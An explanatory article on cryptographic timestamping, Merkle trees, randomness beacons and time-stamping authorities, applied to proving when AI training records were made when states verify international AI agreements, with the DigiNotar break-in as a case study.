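# Proving when a digital record was made: timestamps, public witnesses and the backdating of AI development records

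## What a timestamp can and cannot prove

A timestamp is evidence that a document or file existed at a given time. Such evidence matters when a date settles a dispute, such as which of two inventors had an idea first, or whether a company wrote its safety report before or after an accident. Ways of fixing a date without revealing the content are much older than computers. Robert Hooke found his law of springs in 1660 and first published it as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*. He later printed the solution, *ut tensio sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Readers could learn nothing from the anagram, but once it was in print Hooke could hardly claim to have meant some other law. This is now called a commitment, which means publishing or handing over something that binds its maker to a text they will disclose later.

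Haber and Stornetta, two researchers at the telephone laboratory Bellcore, took up the digital form of the problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They began with two ways of dating paper records. A scientist can fill the numbered, sewn-in pages of a laboratory notebook in order, leave none blank, and have a notary or a manager sign them regularly. Someone without a notary can mail themselves a letter and leave it sealed, so that the postmark dates the contents. Both methods work because tampering with paper leaves marks that an examiner can find, and because an impartial outsider has handled the object. A digital file has neither safeguard. Anyone who holds it can change a word and save it again, the disk may show no trace of the change, and the owner can also edit the "date modified" beside the file name. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed to stamp the data rather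 than the medium, so that a change of even a single bit would show and nobody could attach a wrong date.

### Digests, signatures and trees

In the simplest scheme, the client deposits a copy of every file with a service, which records the time and keeps the copy. Haber and Stornetta point out that the service can read the client's secrets, that both sides must move and store a great deal of data, and that the service may lose or corrupt the files. They also note that it may collude with the client to certify a false date.

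A hash function removes the first two faults. It computes a short string of fixed length, called the digest, from a file of any length. Any change to the file gives a different digest, and nobody can work back from the digest to the file. The client sends only the digest. Later the client produces the file, and the challenger computes its digest and checks whether it matches the one sent. With SHA-256, the most common hash function today, a digest is 256 bits (32 bytes) long.

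A digital signature solves the problem of lost and garbled copies. It is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check with a matching public key. The service adds the date and time to the digest, signs the two together and returns the result. The client can immediately check that the digest and time are correct, and the service doesn't have to store anything. But a dishonest service can still collude with a client by signing last year's date. Haber and Stornetta addressed this with linking, which builds each timestamp from the ones before it so that nobody can insert one later.

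Timestamps also require more of the hash function than signatures do. A signer normally wants the signature to hold, but someone who stamps a record may later want to swap it for another. A dishonest client could search for two different files with the same digest (a collision) before stamping either, then produce whichever one suited him. The hash function must therefore make it infeasible to find any two files with the same digest, not just a second file that matches a given one. For SHA-256, a brute-force search for a collision takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far beyond any computer.

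One timestamp can cover many files. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed doing this with a structure now known as a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had devised for directories of public keys. For example, a 90-day AI training run that saves a checkpoint every hour ends with 2,160 of them. Each checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The operator computes the digest of every checkpoint, joins the digests in pairs, and hashes each pair into a new digest. This reduces the 2,160 digests to 1,080, then 540, and after twelve rounds to a single digest, called the root.

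To show later that checkpoint 1,500 is included under that root, the operator hands over the checkpoint and the twelve digests combined with it on the way up the tree, each marked as left or right. The challenger repeats the twelve steps and compares the result with the root. The list of twelve digests is called the inclusion path, and with SHA-256 it takes 12 × 32 = 384 bytes. The main benefit is that the operator publishes only 32 bytes and can later reveal one checkpoint without revealing the others. The storage saving is minor here, since all 2,160 digests would take only 69,120 bytes, but it matters for longer lists. A billion entries need a path of only 30 digests. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a proposal to use such trees for declarations between nuclear powers, puts the stored data for 10,000 updates a day over 30 years at about 22.3 GB, which would fit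 on a memory stick.

The operator in the example builds a tree over each day's records and publishes the root that evening, because a single root published on day 90 would show only that all the checkpoints existed by then. A path in one day's tree of 24 checkpoints has five digests, and the ninety daily roots total 2,880 bytes. Haber and Stornetta suggested the same routine for companies, which would enter every document's digest in a daily log and timestamp the log at close of business. Companies could then detect whether a listed document had since been changed or gone missing.

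### The two time bounds

A commitment that reaches an outsider at noon on 3 May shows that the record existed by then. This no-later-than bound rests on a property of hash functions that Bayer and colleagues describe. A digest has to come after its document, because nobody can compose a document to fit a digest that is already fixed. The bound does not show how old the record is; the operator may have made it that morning or ten years before.

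A no-earlier-than bound needs the opposite ingredient, something inside the record that nobody could have known sooner. A photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper is the familiar case. If an unpredictable value comes out at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, and a commitment to a record containing that value reaches a witness at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, then someone completed the record between *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub>. (A witness is a party independent of the record's maker that keeps digests as they appear; it does not judge their content.)

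However, an operator can paste this morning's value onto weights that it trained last year, in which case only the combined file dates from today. Haber and Stornetta say of their own schemes that if any time can pass between the making of a document and its stamping, the stamp "should only be considered as evidence that a document has not been back-dated". Both bounds hold for the document itself only when stamping is part of making it. Their example is a telephone switch that will not put through a call until it has received linking data from the previous call, so each call falls between two others.

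A developer could do the same for a training run by letting the day's unpredictable value influence the weights, for instance by deciding the order in which the model receives its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) already proposes deriving the random seed that sets this order from digests of the dataset, so that a trainer cannot pick a convenient order. Mixing the day's value into that seed should also show that the run began after the value became known, provided that someone can test whether the run followed the order.

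Most forgers want an earlier date, but an operator may also want a later one. If it has to account for what its chips did in March, it can pass off checkpoints from an older run as that month's work. The usual kind of timestamp does not protect against this.

Neither bound shows whether the content is true. A false log stamped on 3 May is still false, although nobody can now claim it dates from April. Haber and Stornetta conjectured that no purely algorithmic method can make a document more credible than a timestamp does. If they are right, any further reason to believe an AI training record has to come from rerunning part of the work, from the hardware, or from people who were there.

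### Which AI records matter, and who checks them

Interest in dating AI records comes largely from proposals for rules on AI development that rival states could check. The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes a government that oversees its own companies from governments that oversee one another. The verifier may have very little evidence. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the prover controls the workload, the number formats and the chips' clock speeds, while the verifier has only the readings from one trusted power meter. The verifier has to assume that the declared computation ran, because those readings cannot confirm it.

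Records are meant to fill that gap, above all the training transcript, which contains the training program's settings, the training data in order, and the checkpoints saved along the way. A verifier with the transcript can retrain a short stretch of the run and check whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Choi and colleagues point out that operators of large runs already save checkpoints.

Compute logs, which list what each chip did and when, serve a different purpose from timestamps. They are used to check whether the chips had time left over for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a registry of chip activity. A verifier checks the registry, partly by rerunning some of the listed work, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart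 wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, whose *Summary* (2026) also lists logs for later auditing among the ways to check a large data centre. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, also says that an agreement could compel data centres to produce such logs.

Digests are used because no prover wants to hand over its weights and data. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware freezes the chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and computes a digest of the copy. The digest either stays on the chip until an inspector comes, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The server must acknowledge the digest before the chip resumes work. Only the server gives the snapshot a date that does not depend on the prover's own equipment.

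*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system in which devices tap the data centre's network cables and send out digests of the traffic. The devices don't send times, so the prover and verifier each record on their own clocks when a digest arrives. The verifier holds dated digests but none of the content, and can demand the matching bytes at any time. The prover must therefore store those exact bytes or be able to reproduce them bit for bit.

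All of this assumes that an agreement is in force. Shavit's worked figures, for example, are chosen to catch a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. During a conflict, neither side will let inspectors into its laboratories. The two sides can still send each other digests, and the verifier can check these against the files after a ceasefire or a treaty, as long as it has kept the digests and the prover has kept the files.

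The delay even has an advantage. Haber and Stornetta observed that many business documents are "tamper-unpredictable". When a company writes them, it does not know which will turn out to be incriminating or what it would need to change, and by the time it finds out, others already hold the stamps. Similarly, a laboratory at war does not know what limit a later treaty will set, but it may be able to guess, and a guess is enough for it to prepare more than one version of events.

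### The state as adversary

The problem is hardest when the prover is a state and every company and laboratory on its territory works with it. Cankaya assumes this worst case, and Shavit notes that a government might force several firms to contribute chips to one covert run. Such a state controls the machines that train the models and the clocks that date their files. It also controls the networks, so it can delay or block whatever leaves the country. It can order a domestic time-stamping authority (a service that signs digests together with the current time) to sign any date. Its courts can certify the result, and its press and libraries can, with enough effort, replace an old newspaper issue. Safeguards built into the chips don't help much on their own. Shavit reports that hardware security experts generally believe an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat them, though a later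 inspection may find the damage.

The state cannot recall a digest that foreign parties already hold, and it does not control their clocks. It cannot know in advance the unpredictable values that others will publish. Unless it has secretly broken the hash function, it cannot create a new file that matches an old digest. It may still be able to hack foreign archives, since Cankaya credits both sides with the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. One copy on one foreign server is therefore weak protection.

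Shavit also makes an assumption about motive, treating the prover as what cryptographers call a "covert adversary", one that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. In Cankaya's version, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the likelihood of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This assumption seems a poor fit for a state at war, which may have publicly torn up its agreements. It is still reasonable for records of the past, because a forged history is worthless unless somebody believes it. Missing records are harder to interpret. Shavit would count a prover's refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, like a firm's refusal of an audit. But a state that lost data centres to bombing can blame the bombing for its missing checkpoints, and may be telling the truth.

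Such a state can falsify its records in five ways:

- Backdating: it makes a record, or the proof of its time, after the event and gives it an earlier date.
- Fabrication at the time: it writes a false record on the day and commits to it on the day.
- Many prepared versions: it commits to several conflicting accounts as events unfold and later opens the one that suits it.
- Omission: it commits to true records of some of its work and to nothing for the rest.
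- A split view: the operator of a list of digests, under the state's orders, shows different histories to different readers.

A timestamp directly counters only backdating, not fabrication or omission. Fabrication can be easy. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer can fake a transcript by declaring that the run started from the finished weights, unless the rules restrict how a run may begin. Detecting omissions requires a search for undeclared computing, including hidden data centres, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate task from checking declared work. A timestamp on a declared record does not help with that search.

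## Preparing the record before it is stamped

A timestamp covers whatever bytes the prover submits, even if they were badly prepared. An operator gains nothing from a valid timestamp on a digest that it can't later match to a file, or that it could match to several different records.

The practice of committing to training records before any inspection goes back to Shavit. In his proposal, the prover first gives the verifier only digests of the training transcript. It later brings the data, settings and checkpoints to a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, where they check the files against the digests and rerun parts of the training. Shavit left open how to make a false transcript hard to build, and Choi and colleagues supplied the first practical tests. Systems from 2026 commit far more often, after every pass over the data or every training step.

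### From files to one digest a day

The operator begins by fixing a format, so that the same record always gives the same digest. A hash function works on bytes, so two files that list the same settings in a different order have unrelated digests, as do two files that write the same number as 0.001 and as 1e-3. Checkpoints have this problem too, because a large model's weights are spread across many chips, and the saving software may write the pieces in any order or add the time of saving. Before the run starts, the operator should write down which fields each entry has, how it encodes numbers and how it joins the pieces. It should commit to this description on the first day, together with the software that reads the files. Otherwise it could later choose a program that interprets the old bytes differently.

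The encoding must also give different records different bytes. If the software strings the fields together, "run 1, hour 23" and "run 12, hour 3" both become 123. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying how a model was trained, uses an encoding in which no two records share the same bytes. With some ciphers, a sender can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to different texts under two keys, so an operator that stores its records encrypted should hash the plain text.

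An entry must contain enough for someone else to continue the training from it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking training runs in scientific work, saves the weights, the list of data batches used, and the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). It also saves the state of the random alterations that the software makes to the training images.

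Next, the operator adds a secret random value to each entry. Without it, anyone could guess a file, hash the guess and compare the digests. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate how much of the text a language model sends to its users could be guessed this way. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each digest covers one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities once and then look up every token. A single chip of the kind built for Bitcoin mining computes about 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> digests a month, enough to cover every sequence of three tokens, or of nearly seven if only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point.

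A checkpoint with billions of weights is too large to guess, but someone who has the digest of a short log entry, such as one that gives the number of chips in use or notes that a run failed, can hash likely texts until one matches. Hashing 32 random bytes together with the entry prevents this. Each entry needs its own random value, because the inclusion path for one entry contains its neighbour's digest, and a verifier who had the path and a shared value could guess the neighbour's text. The prover still can't change the text, since finding another text and value with the same digest would take a collision. The operator has to store the value with the record, because the digest can't be recomputed without it.

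Then the operator numbers every entry. An inclusion path shows that an entry is under the root but not what else is there, so an operator could leave out a bad hour and no path would show it. In the running example, each entry carries the facility's name, the day, the hour and the attempt number. The attempt number is needed because training runs often break down. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's report of 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a 90-day run would stop about 700 times. After a stop, the operator repeats the work lost since the last checkpoint, and sometimes goes back further because the training has gone wrong. An honest record may therefore hold two versions of the same hour.

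Each checkpoint entry should also include the digest of the checkpoint before it. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol lacks this link, so a scientist could commit pieces of one run and submit the model from another.

The operator now builds the day's tree with 64 places, enough for 24 hourly checkpoints, repeated hours, the compute log, the settings and the list of training data. An inclusion path takes six digests. Each place has a fixed meaning, and an unused place holds an entry marking it as empty, with its own random value so that outsiders can't tell it from the rest. The fixed size also avoids a flaw in some tree designs, such as Bitcoin's, which repeats the last digest when a row has an odd number of them and so allows two different lists to have the same root.

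A verifier can't check anything smaller than one entry. Cankaya and colleagues point out that if one digest covered a whole month of traffic, the verifier would need to redo a month of computation to check it. Here each entry covers an hour of training, which would take about four days to redo on a cluster with a hundredth of the operator's capacity.

Finally, the operator keeps the original files, because a digest proves nothing without its file. Repeating the training can't replace a lost checkpoint, because small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers lead to slightly different weights, and a near match fails the digest check just as a forgery does. Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take terabytes. At two terabytes each, the 2,160 checkpoints take up 4,320 terabytes. Cankaya and colleagues quote €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, so one copy needs 155 drives and costs about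 €77,500. They also estimate the cost of a much larger archive, a year of everything that 100,000 chips send to users. Even in a deliberately wasteful format, it comes to €22.5 million, less than 1% of what such a data centre costs. Storage is therefore affordable, but a state at war also needs a copy outside the data centre, which may be a target.

### How often to commit

The choice of interval determines how long the operator can still change an entry before its digest leaves the country.

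| Interval | Digests in 90 days | Longest time for rewriting | What outsiders can infer from the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 2,160 (69,120 bytes) | 1 hour | Stops and restarts, if each message follows a checkpoint |
| Daily | 90 (2,880 bytes) | 24 hours | Idle days, if the operator skips them |
| Weekly | 13 (416 bytes) | 7 days | Roughly when the run began and ended |

The amount of data is negligible in all three cases. The time left for rewriting matters more for some records than for others. Someone can invent a compute log in minutes, so an hourly commitment hardly hinders a forger who knows in advance what to write. A false checkpoint that will survive a rerun requires real training, and a day's worth of that training occupies the same chips for a day.

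The main benefit of a short interval is that it gives the operator less time to alter records after learning how events turned out. If a laboratory has an accident at two in the afternoon, an operator that commits hourly can't change the morning's entries in response, whereas one that commits in the evening has several hours to change them. With a weekly interval, the operator may know how a battle or a round of negotiations ended before it commits to what its chips were doing at the time. Losing a weekly message also leaves a whole week of records undated.

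Sending messages more often leaks more information. Liu and Sharma stream a record of every training step to the verifier, which suits open research but would show an enemy how fast the run was going. An operator can easily reduce this leak by sending a 32-byte root at the same minute every day, whether or not the chips were working. The root is the same length whatever data it covers. Cankaya and colleagues take a similar precaution in their network device, where equipment controlled by the prover forwards the digests on its own schedule, so their spacing carries no information.

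Daily commitment seems the best default for a state at war, but hourly commitment is better where there is a dependable connection to foreign recipients. Computing hourly digests without sending them out doesn't give the same benefit, because an operator is committed only to the digests it has sent to someone else.

### Many prepared versions

A stamped digest doesn't show how many other digests the prover has had stamped. Suppose an operator expects a treaty to limit training runs to 10,000 chips. Every evening it writes a true log with 16,000 chips and a false one with 9,000, and sends both digests abroad to be stamped. After the ceasefire it reveals whichever log suits it, with a genuine timestamp.

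An operator can easily stamp two versions of its log each day and later show only one. Over 90 days this takes 180 short messages, and if the operator can choose either version for each day, it has 2<sup>90</sup> possible histories, about 10<sup>27</sup>. If every entry contains the previous day's root, it can choose only between the two complete series. The operator can also put both logs in the same tree, under one root, and later show the path to only one of them, so counting the digests that arrive is not enough to detect a second log.

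Preparing a false record before it is stamped works best for logs, settings and declarations. False checkpoints take more computing power to prepare, but a state with spare chips could train a modest second model alongside the real one and later present it as the whole programme.

The simplest remedy is to require one numbered series of digests from each facility. The recipient accepts one digest for each number, and a second signed digest with the same number is evidence of cheating. This works only if recipients compare what they have received, since the prover may send different digests with the same number to different countries. The verifier must also settle the list of facilities before the messages begin, because a state could register one data centre under two names or have a friendly company send a second version of the record.

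Fixing the number of entries in the tree helps prevent an operator from putting several versions of a record under one root. If place 14 always holds the checkpoint saved at 14:00, the tree has no place for another version of it. But the tree needs spare places for repeated hours, and an operator could hide another version in one of them. A verifier can find it only by having that place opened.

This is why the prover must also be required to open every entry, which reveals both the true and the false log and shows that they contradict each other. For reasons of secrecy, no laboratory will show all its records to a rival outside a sealed facility such as Shavit's trusted cluster. Opening entries at random achieves much of the same effect. If the operator hid a second version in one of the 64 places every day, 191 entries drawn at random from the 5,760 would include at least one of the hidden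 ones with 95% probability. The prover must not be allowed to refuse any entry that is drawn, or it will report the incriminating ones lost.

Liu and Sharma have a stricter rule for training runs. Each run must include a single-use number, the verifier registers one attempt per number, and an interrupted run counts as rejected. This prevents a trainer from starting over until it gets a certificate that happens to miss its cheating. But at 700 interruptions in 90 days, the rule taken literally would reject every large run. A workable version would let a run resume under its old number if it recorded each interruption.

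Nguyen and colleagues instead have scientists post a full specification, or blueprint, of each run they want verified, and the shared ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict. Rejected attempts therefore stay visible, but trial runs before the posting go unrecorded. All these rules work by making versions conflict, so they don't stop a prover that chooses one false story at the start and keeps to it.

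### Adding a fresh value for the no-earlier-than bound

The fresh value usually comes from a randomness beacon, a public service that releases unpredictable numbers on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes a signed 512-bit value every minute. The drand network releases a value every few seconds. A group of independent organisations computes each drand value jointly, so a few of them cannot learn it early on their own. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block also works, and a new block appears about every ten minutes.

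NIST's randomness beacon, drand and Bitcoin block hashes require different kinds of trust. NIST could know its values in advance, which makes its beacon useless as evidence when the United States is the prover. With drand, several organisations would have to conspire to learn values early. A Bitcoin miner can discard a block whose hash it dislikes, forfeiting the reward, but it can't foresee the hash of a block that nobody has found. The operator can also hash several of these values together, and nobody could have known the result before the release of the last truly unpredictable value.

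Two governments that are still in contact could generate a random number together instead of relying on a public source. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol, in which each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them with a simple calculation. Neither side can steer the result except by refusing to reveal its number. But a third country that wasn't present would have no reason to believe the outcome, so public beacons are better for records that others may need to judge.

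To date the weights and not just the file around them, the operator can mix the value into the seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the dataset. Their trainer computes this seed, the number from which software generates its "random" choices, as

*s* = H(H(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ H(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*<sub>a</sub>) ∘ *r*)

where H is the hash function, the *d*s are the items of training data, ∘ means joining end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. A change to a single bit of the data gives an unrelated order, so a cheat can't design data that steers the weights towards a chosen result.

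The operator would add the day's beacon value to this list. But a single seed at the start dates only the start of the run. To date later days, the operator can adapt the variant for data that arrives in batches, which uses a new seed for each batch, and derive each day's data order from that day's beacon value.

A verifier can test whether the model trained in the stated order. Choi and colleagues found that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just trained on. For each sampled item from the stated hour, the verifier checks whether the model's advantage on it jumped by more than the median jump for the whole training set. If the stated order is false, about half of the items will pass, and 70 or more out of 100 will pass only about once in 25,000 tests. Sampling 1% of the data for their tests adds about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They ran their main experiments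 on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and found the same effect in models of up to a billion. The effect was clearer in larger models but weakened towards the end of training.

The seeding method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist until the training produces it. This is a serious gap for dating modern models, whose training often ends with a long stage of reinforcement learning. The operator could still let the beacon choose each day's tasks, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

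Even a perfect seed doesn't restrict what the operator does between the beacon's release and the stamp. If the value is released at midnight and the record is stamped the following midnight, the operator has 24 hours to write any log it likes, or to try several training runs and keep the one it prefers. It can shorten the interval for some entries by putting the newest value into each hourly checkpoint. The checkpoint saved at 23:00 must then have been made in the last hour before the stamp, but the one saved at 01:00 could still have been made at any time up to midnight.

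An operator could also take last year's model, train it for one day using today's data order, and present the result as today's work. To rule this out, the verifier has to trace the checkpoints back to the first day of training and confirm that the initial weights came from a seed containing that day's beacon value.

### Drawing the sample after the commitment

Verifiers can't rerun a whole training run for every check, so they test a sample, which they must draw after the prover has committed. A prover that knew which hours the verifier would check could train honestly in those hours and invent the rest. Shavit applies the same reasoning to the snapshots that chips take of their own memory, which must come at random moments so that the prover can't swap in false weights just before each one. He adds that the prover also commits without knowing which tests the verifier will use, so verifiers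 can keep some of their methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the probability of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of records are misreported and 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of catching at least one, since 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> is about 0.04. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is large. A 95% chance of catching one takes about 300 checks if 1% of records are false, and 29 if 10% are.

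In the running example, each check repeats an hour of the run, so 29 checks take 1.3% of the original computation and 300 take 14%. It is therefore practical for a verifier to look for large falsifications but not for small ones. If only one of the 2,160 hours is false, a verifier who makes 300 checks will find it about one time in seven.

SciCheck tests this approach. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 training steps. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist commits to that epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root. The verifier then draws segments using randomness that didn't exist when the scientist made the commitment, such as the hash of the next block. For each segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the 50 steps and compares the result with the committed checkpoint at the end.

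Nguyen and colleagues tried this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, combining it with a statistical model that looks for anomalies in the training record. The whole system had F1 scores of 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 for the three kinds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when cheats get through and when honest runs fail. The system rejected no honest runs for two of the kinds and 4.4% for the third. It caught all the cheats that tampered with every step. Cheating was harder to detect when a scientist stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with noisy copies of real statistics. None of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at telling such records from honest ones, so only the reruns gave protection.

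With ten segments per run, the formula gives an upper bound on the pass rate of 35% for runs missing a tenth of their training and 3% for runs missing three tenths. The measured rates were 31–47% and 2–4%, and no run missing half its training passed. In one case, a segment with 35 of its 50 steps honestly computed had an error within the verifier's tolerance for hardware noise.

The evidence is limited because the experiments drew the segments at the start of each run, didn't implement the commitments to a ledger, and used networks thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that if segments are drawn epoch by epoch, the scientist can invent the rest of the run once all the planned draws have appeared, because nobody will check it. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the scientist can't predict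 later draws from earlier ones. The epoch-by-epoch method lets the scientist delete undrawn checkpoints and cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A prover that may not face inspection until after a war can't do this, because it must keep everything until the verifier draws its sample years later.

Liu and Sharma use the record to select which steps to check. Software on the trainer's machines commits to the model's state before and after each step, then hashes the commitments to decide whether to repeat the step. It repeats 1% of steps, and training a model with two billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. The method needs no outside randomness, but the trainer must not be able to calculate the selection in advance. Otherwise it could keep changing a harmless detail of the record and hashing again until the checks missed the false steps. If a tenth of the steps were false and 29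 were checked, this would take about 21 attempts. Liu and Sharma prevent this with a secret key inside an obfuscated program, and they assume that the trainer can't copy or forge it. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but it is less so for a state that owns the machines and has years to study the program. The steps to check should therefore be selected with a beacon value released after the last stamp.

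If a war destroyed 5% of the originals, an honest prover would fail to produce at least one of 29 drawn files 77% of the time, so the verifier can't treat every missing file as evidence of cheating. But if it accepts every excuse, a dishonest prover could claim to have lost any file that would expose it. The prover should therefore list its losses before the draw, when it doesn't yet know which files the verifier will ask for. The verifier can then count the listed files as possibly false and treat any drawn file that is missing but unlisted as a failed check.

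## Getting a stamp from an authority, and linking stamps into a chain

The operator now has a root for the day and needs an outsider to date it. Operators usually ask a time-stamping authority to do this. The standard protocol is RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which specifies the messages that the client and the authority exchange and the checks that the client must make.

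### Requesting and checking a stamp

The operator's request contains the 32-byte root, the name of the hash function that produced it, and usually a nonce, a large random number used only once. The authority checks that the root has the right length and must not examine it any further. It then adds the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), optionally with a margin of error, and a unique serial number. It copies the root and the nonce into its reply, signs the reply with a key reserved for timestamps, and returns it. Adams and colleagues call this signed reply a token. The token doesn't name the operator, which is another reason for every entry in the record to carry the facility's name.

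If a token gives the time as 20:00:00 with a margin of one second, the authority signed it between 19:59:59 and 20:00:01. Two such tokens show which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart or the authority has promised that the stated times always follow the true order.

The operator should check the token at once. The digest and hash function must match the ones the operator sent, the signature must be valid, and the authority's certificate must still be in force. The operator also compares the token's time with its own clock, or checks that the nonce came back unchanged. The nonce protects against someone on the network resending an old reply. In the running example every root is new, so an old reply would fail the digest check anyway. A state that controls the network can also delay the request, but that only gives the record a later date.

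Anyone can run an authority. The standard allows an organisation to run one for internal use, although a rival would have little reason to trust its tokens. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, a court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or isn't "qualified". If the timestamp is qualified, the court must also presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data is intact. According to Anchorify's *eIDAS Qualified Timestamps*, a vendor's guide, this moves the burden of proof to whoever challenges the stamp. The issuer of a qualified timestamp must appear on the EU Trusted List, which national supervisory bodies maintain.

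Under Article 42 of the regulation, *Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps*, the stamp must bind the date to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes, the clock must follow UTC, and the provider must sign or seal the result. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) adds technical rules, such as keeping the signing key in a certified security device, scanning networks for weaknesses every quarter, and accepting requests in the RFC 3161 format. Supervisors presume that providers that follow these rules meet the law's requirements.

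These rules are useful in a commercial lawsuit, but they don't bind a government outside the EU. A verifier would give the presumption little weight if the state whose records were in question supervised the issuer.

### Signing a past date

The signature on a token shows that someone used the authority's key to sign its contents, including the date, but not that the date is correct. The authority can backdate a record by entering an earlier date and an unused serial number, then signing as usual. The standard requires serial numbers to be unique but not consecutive, so the number doesn't reveal the late addition. The false token has the same format as a true one and an equally valid signature, so no test of the token itself can tell them apart.

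Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* (1998), name this as one of two weaknesses of simple signed timestamps, the other being that a leaked key makes all the old stamps unreliable. The paper reports wide agreement that a secure system can't depend only on keys or other secrets. A certified device makes a key harder to steal, but it still signs whatever its owner submits, so a state that can give the owner orders doesn't need to steal the key.

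Adams and colleagues accept that once a key has leaked, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. If an old stamp contradicted a state's story, the state could exploit this by announcing that someone had stolen the key, which would cast doubt on every stamp from that authority.

There are two suggested ways to separate true tokens from false ones after an authority's key leaks. The authority can keep an audit trail of every token it has issued, or the client can get a second token from a different authority. The operator in the example can easily use several authorities. Sending each day's root to three authorities in three countries takes 270 requests over 90 days, and a forger would then need all three keys. An audit trail helps only if the forger can't rewrite it, and a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011 showed how that safeguard can fail.

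### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a notaries' venture. It issued certificates, which are signed statements that a certain public key belongs to a certain website, person or ministry, and web browsers worldwide accepted its signature. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report on the break-in at DigiNotar by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch government, dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011, through DigiNotar's web servers. By 1 July the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the signing servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. The first false certificate, for Google's addresses, followed on 10 July.

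DigiNotar noticed nine days later, when staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its back-office records. They revoked the false certificates they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised the company in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately telling its customers or the government. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning his browser had shown him. Someone had been using a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

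The company kept its signing keys in a hardware device that never released them unencrypted, and staff activated them with smartcards. The intruder didn't have to extract the keys, because controlling the servers was enough to get signatures from keys that were active at the time.

The investigators then tried to establish what the intruder had signed. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates, and these servers generally kept their logs on their own disks. Fox-IT found evidence that someone had tampered with logs and deleted or altered database records. The server that issued certificates with the legal force of a handwritten signature stopped logging for eight hours on 2 July, yet its log files passed the software's built-in integrity check. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but did not consider the list complete, and warned that an absence of suspicious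 entries in the logs proved nothing.

The software may also have been able to produce certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. DigiNotar's staff did something similar when they couldn't find the false Google certificate in their system. They created another one with the same serial number and revoked that. Since nobody could rule out further forgeries, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, and the genuine ones had to be abandoned too.

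The intruder forged certificates, apparently to read people's e-mail, so the case is not evidence that anyone has backdated a timestamp. A single break-in also can't show how often authorities lose control of their keys. But a time-stamping authority signs with the same kind of key in the same kind of device, and investigators at DigiNotar could not confidently separate true signatures from false ones using either the device or the logs. An audit trail kept on a time-stamping authority's own machines would have the same weakness.

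Comparisons with the back-office records and a browser in Iran, both outside the signing servers, exposed the forgeries. When a state orders its own authority to cooperate, the staff can alter the back-office records too, so the comparison has to be with something outside the state.

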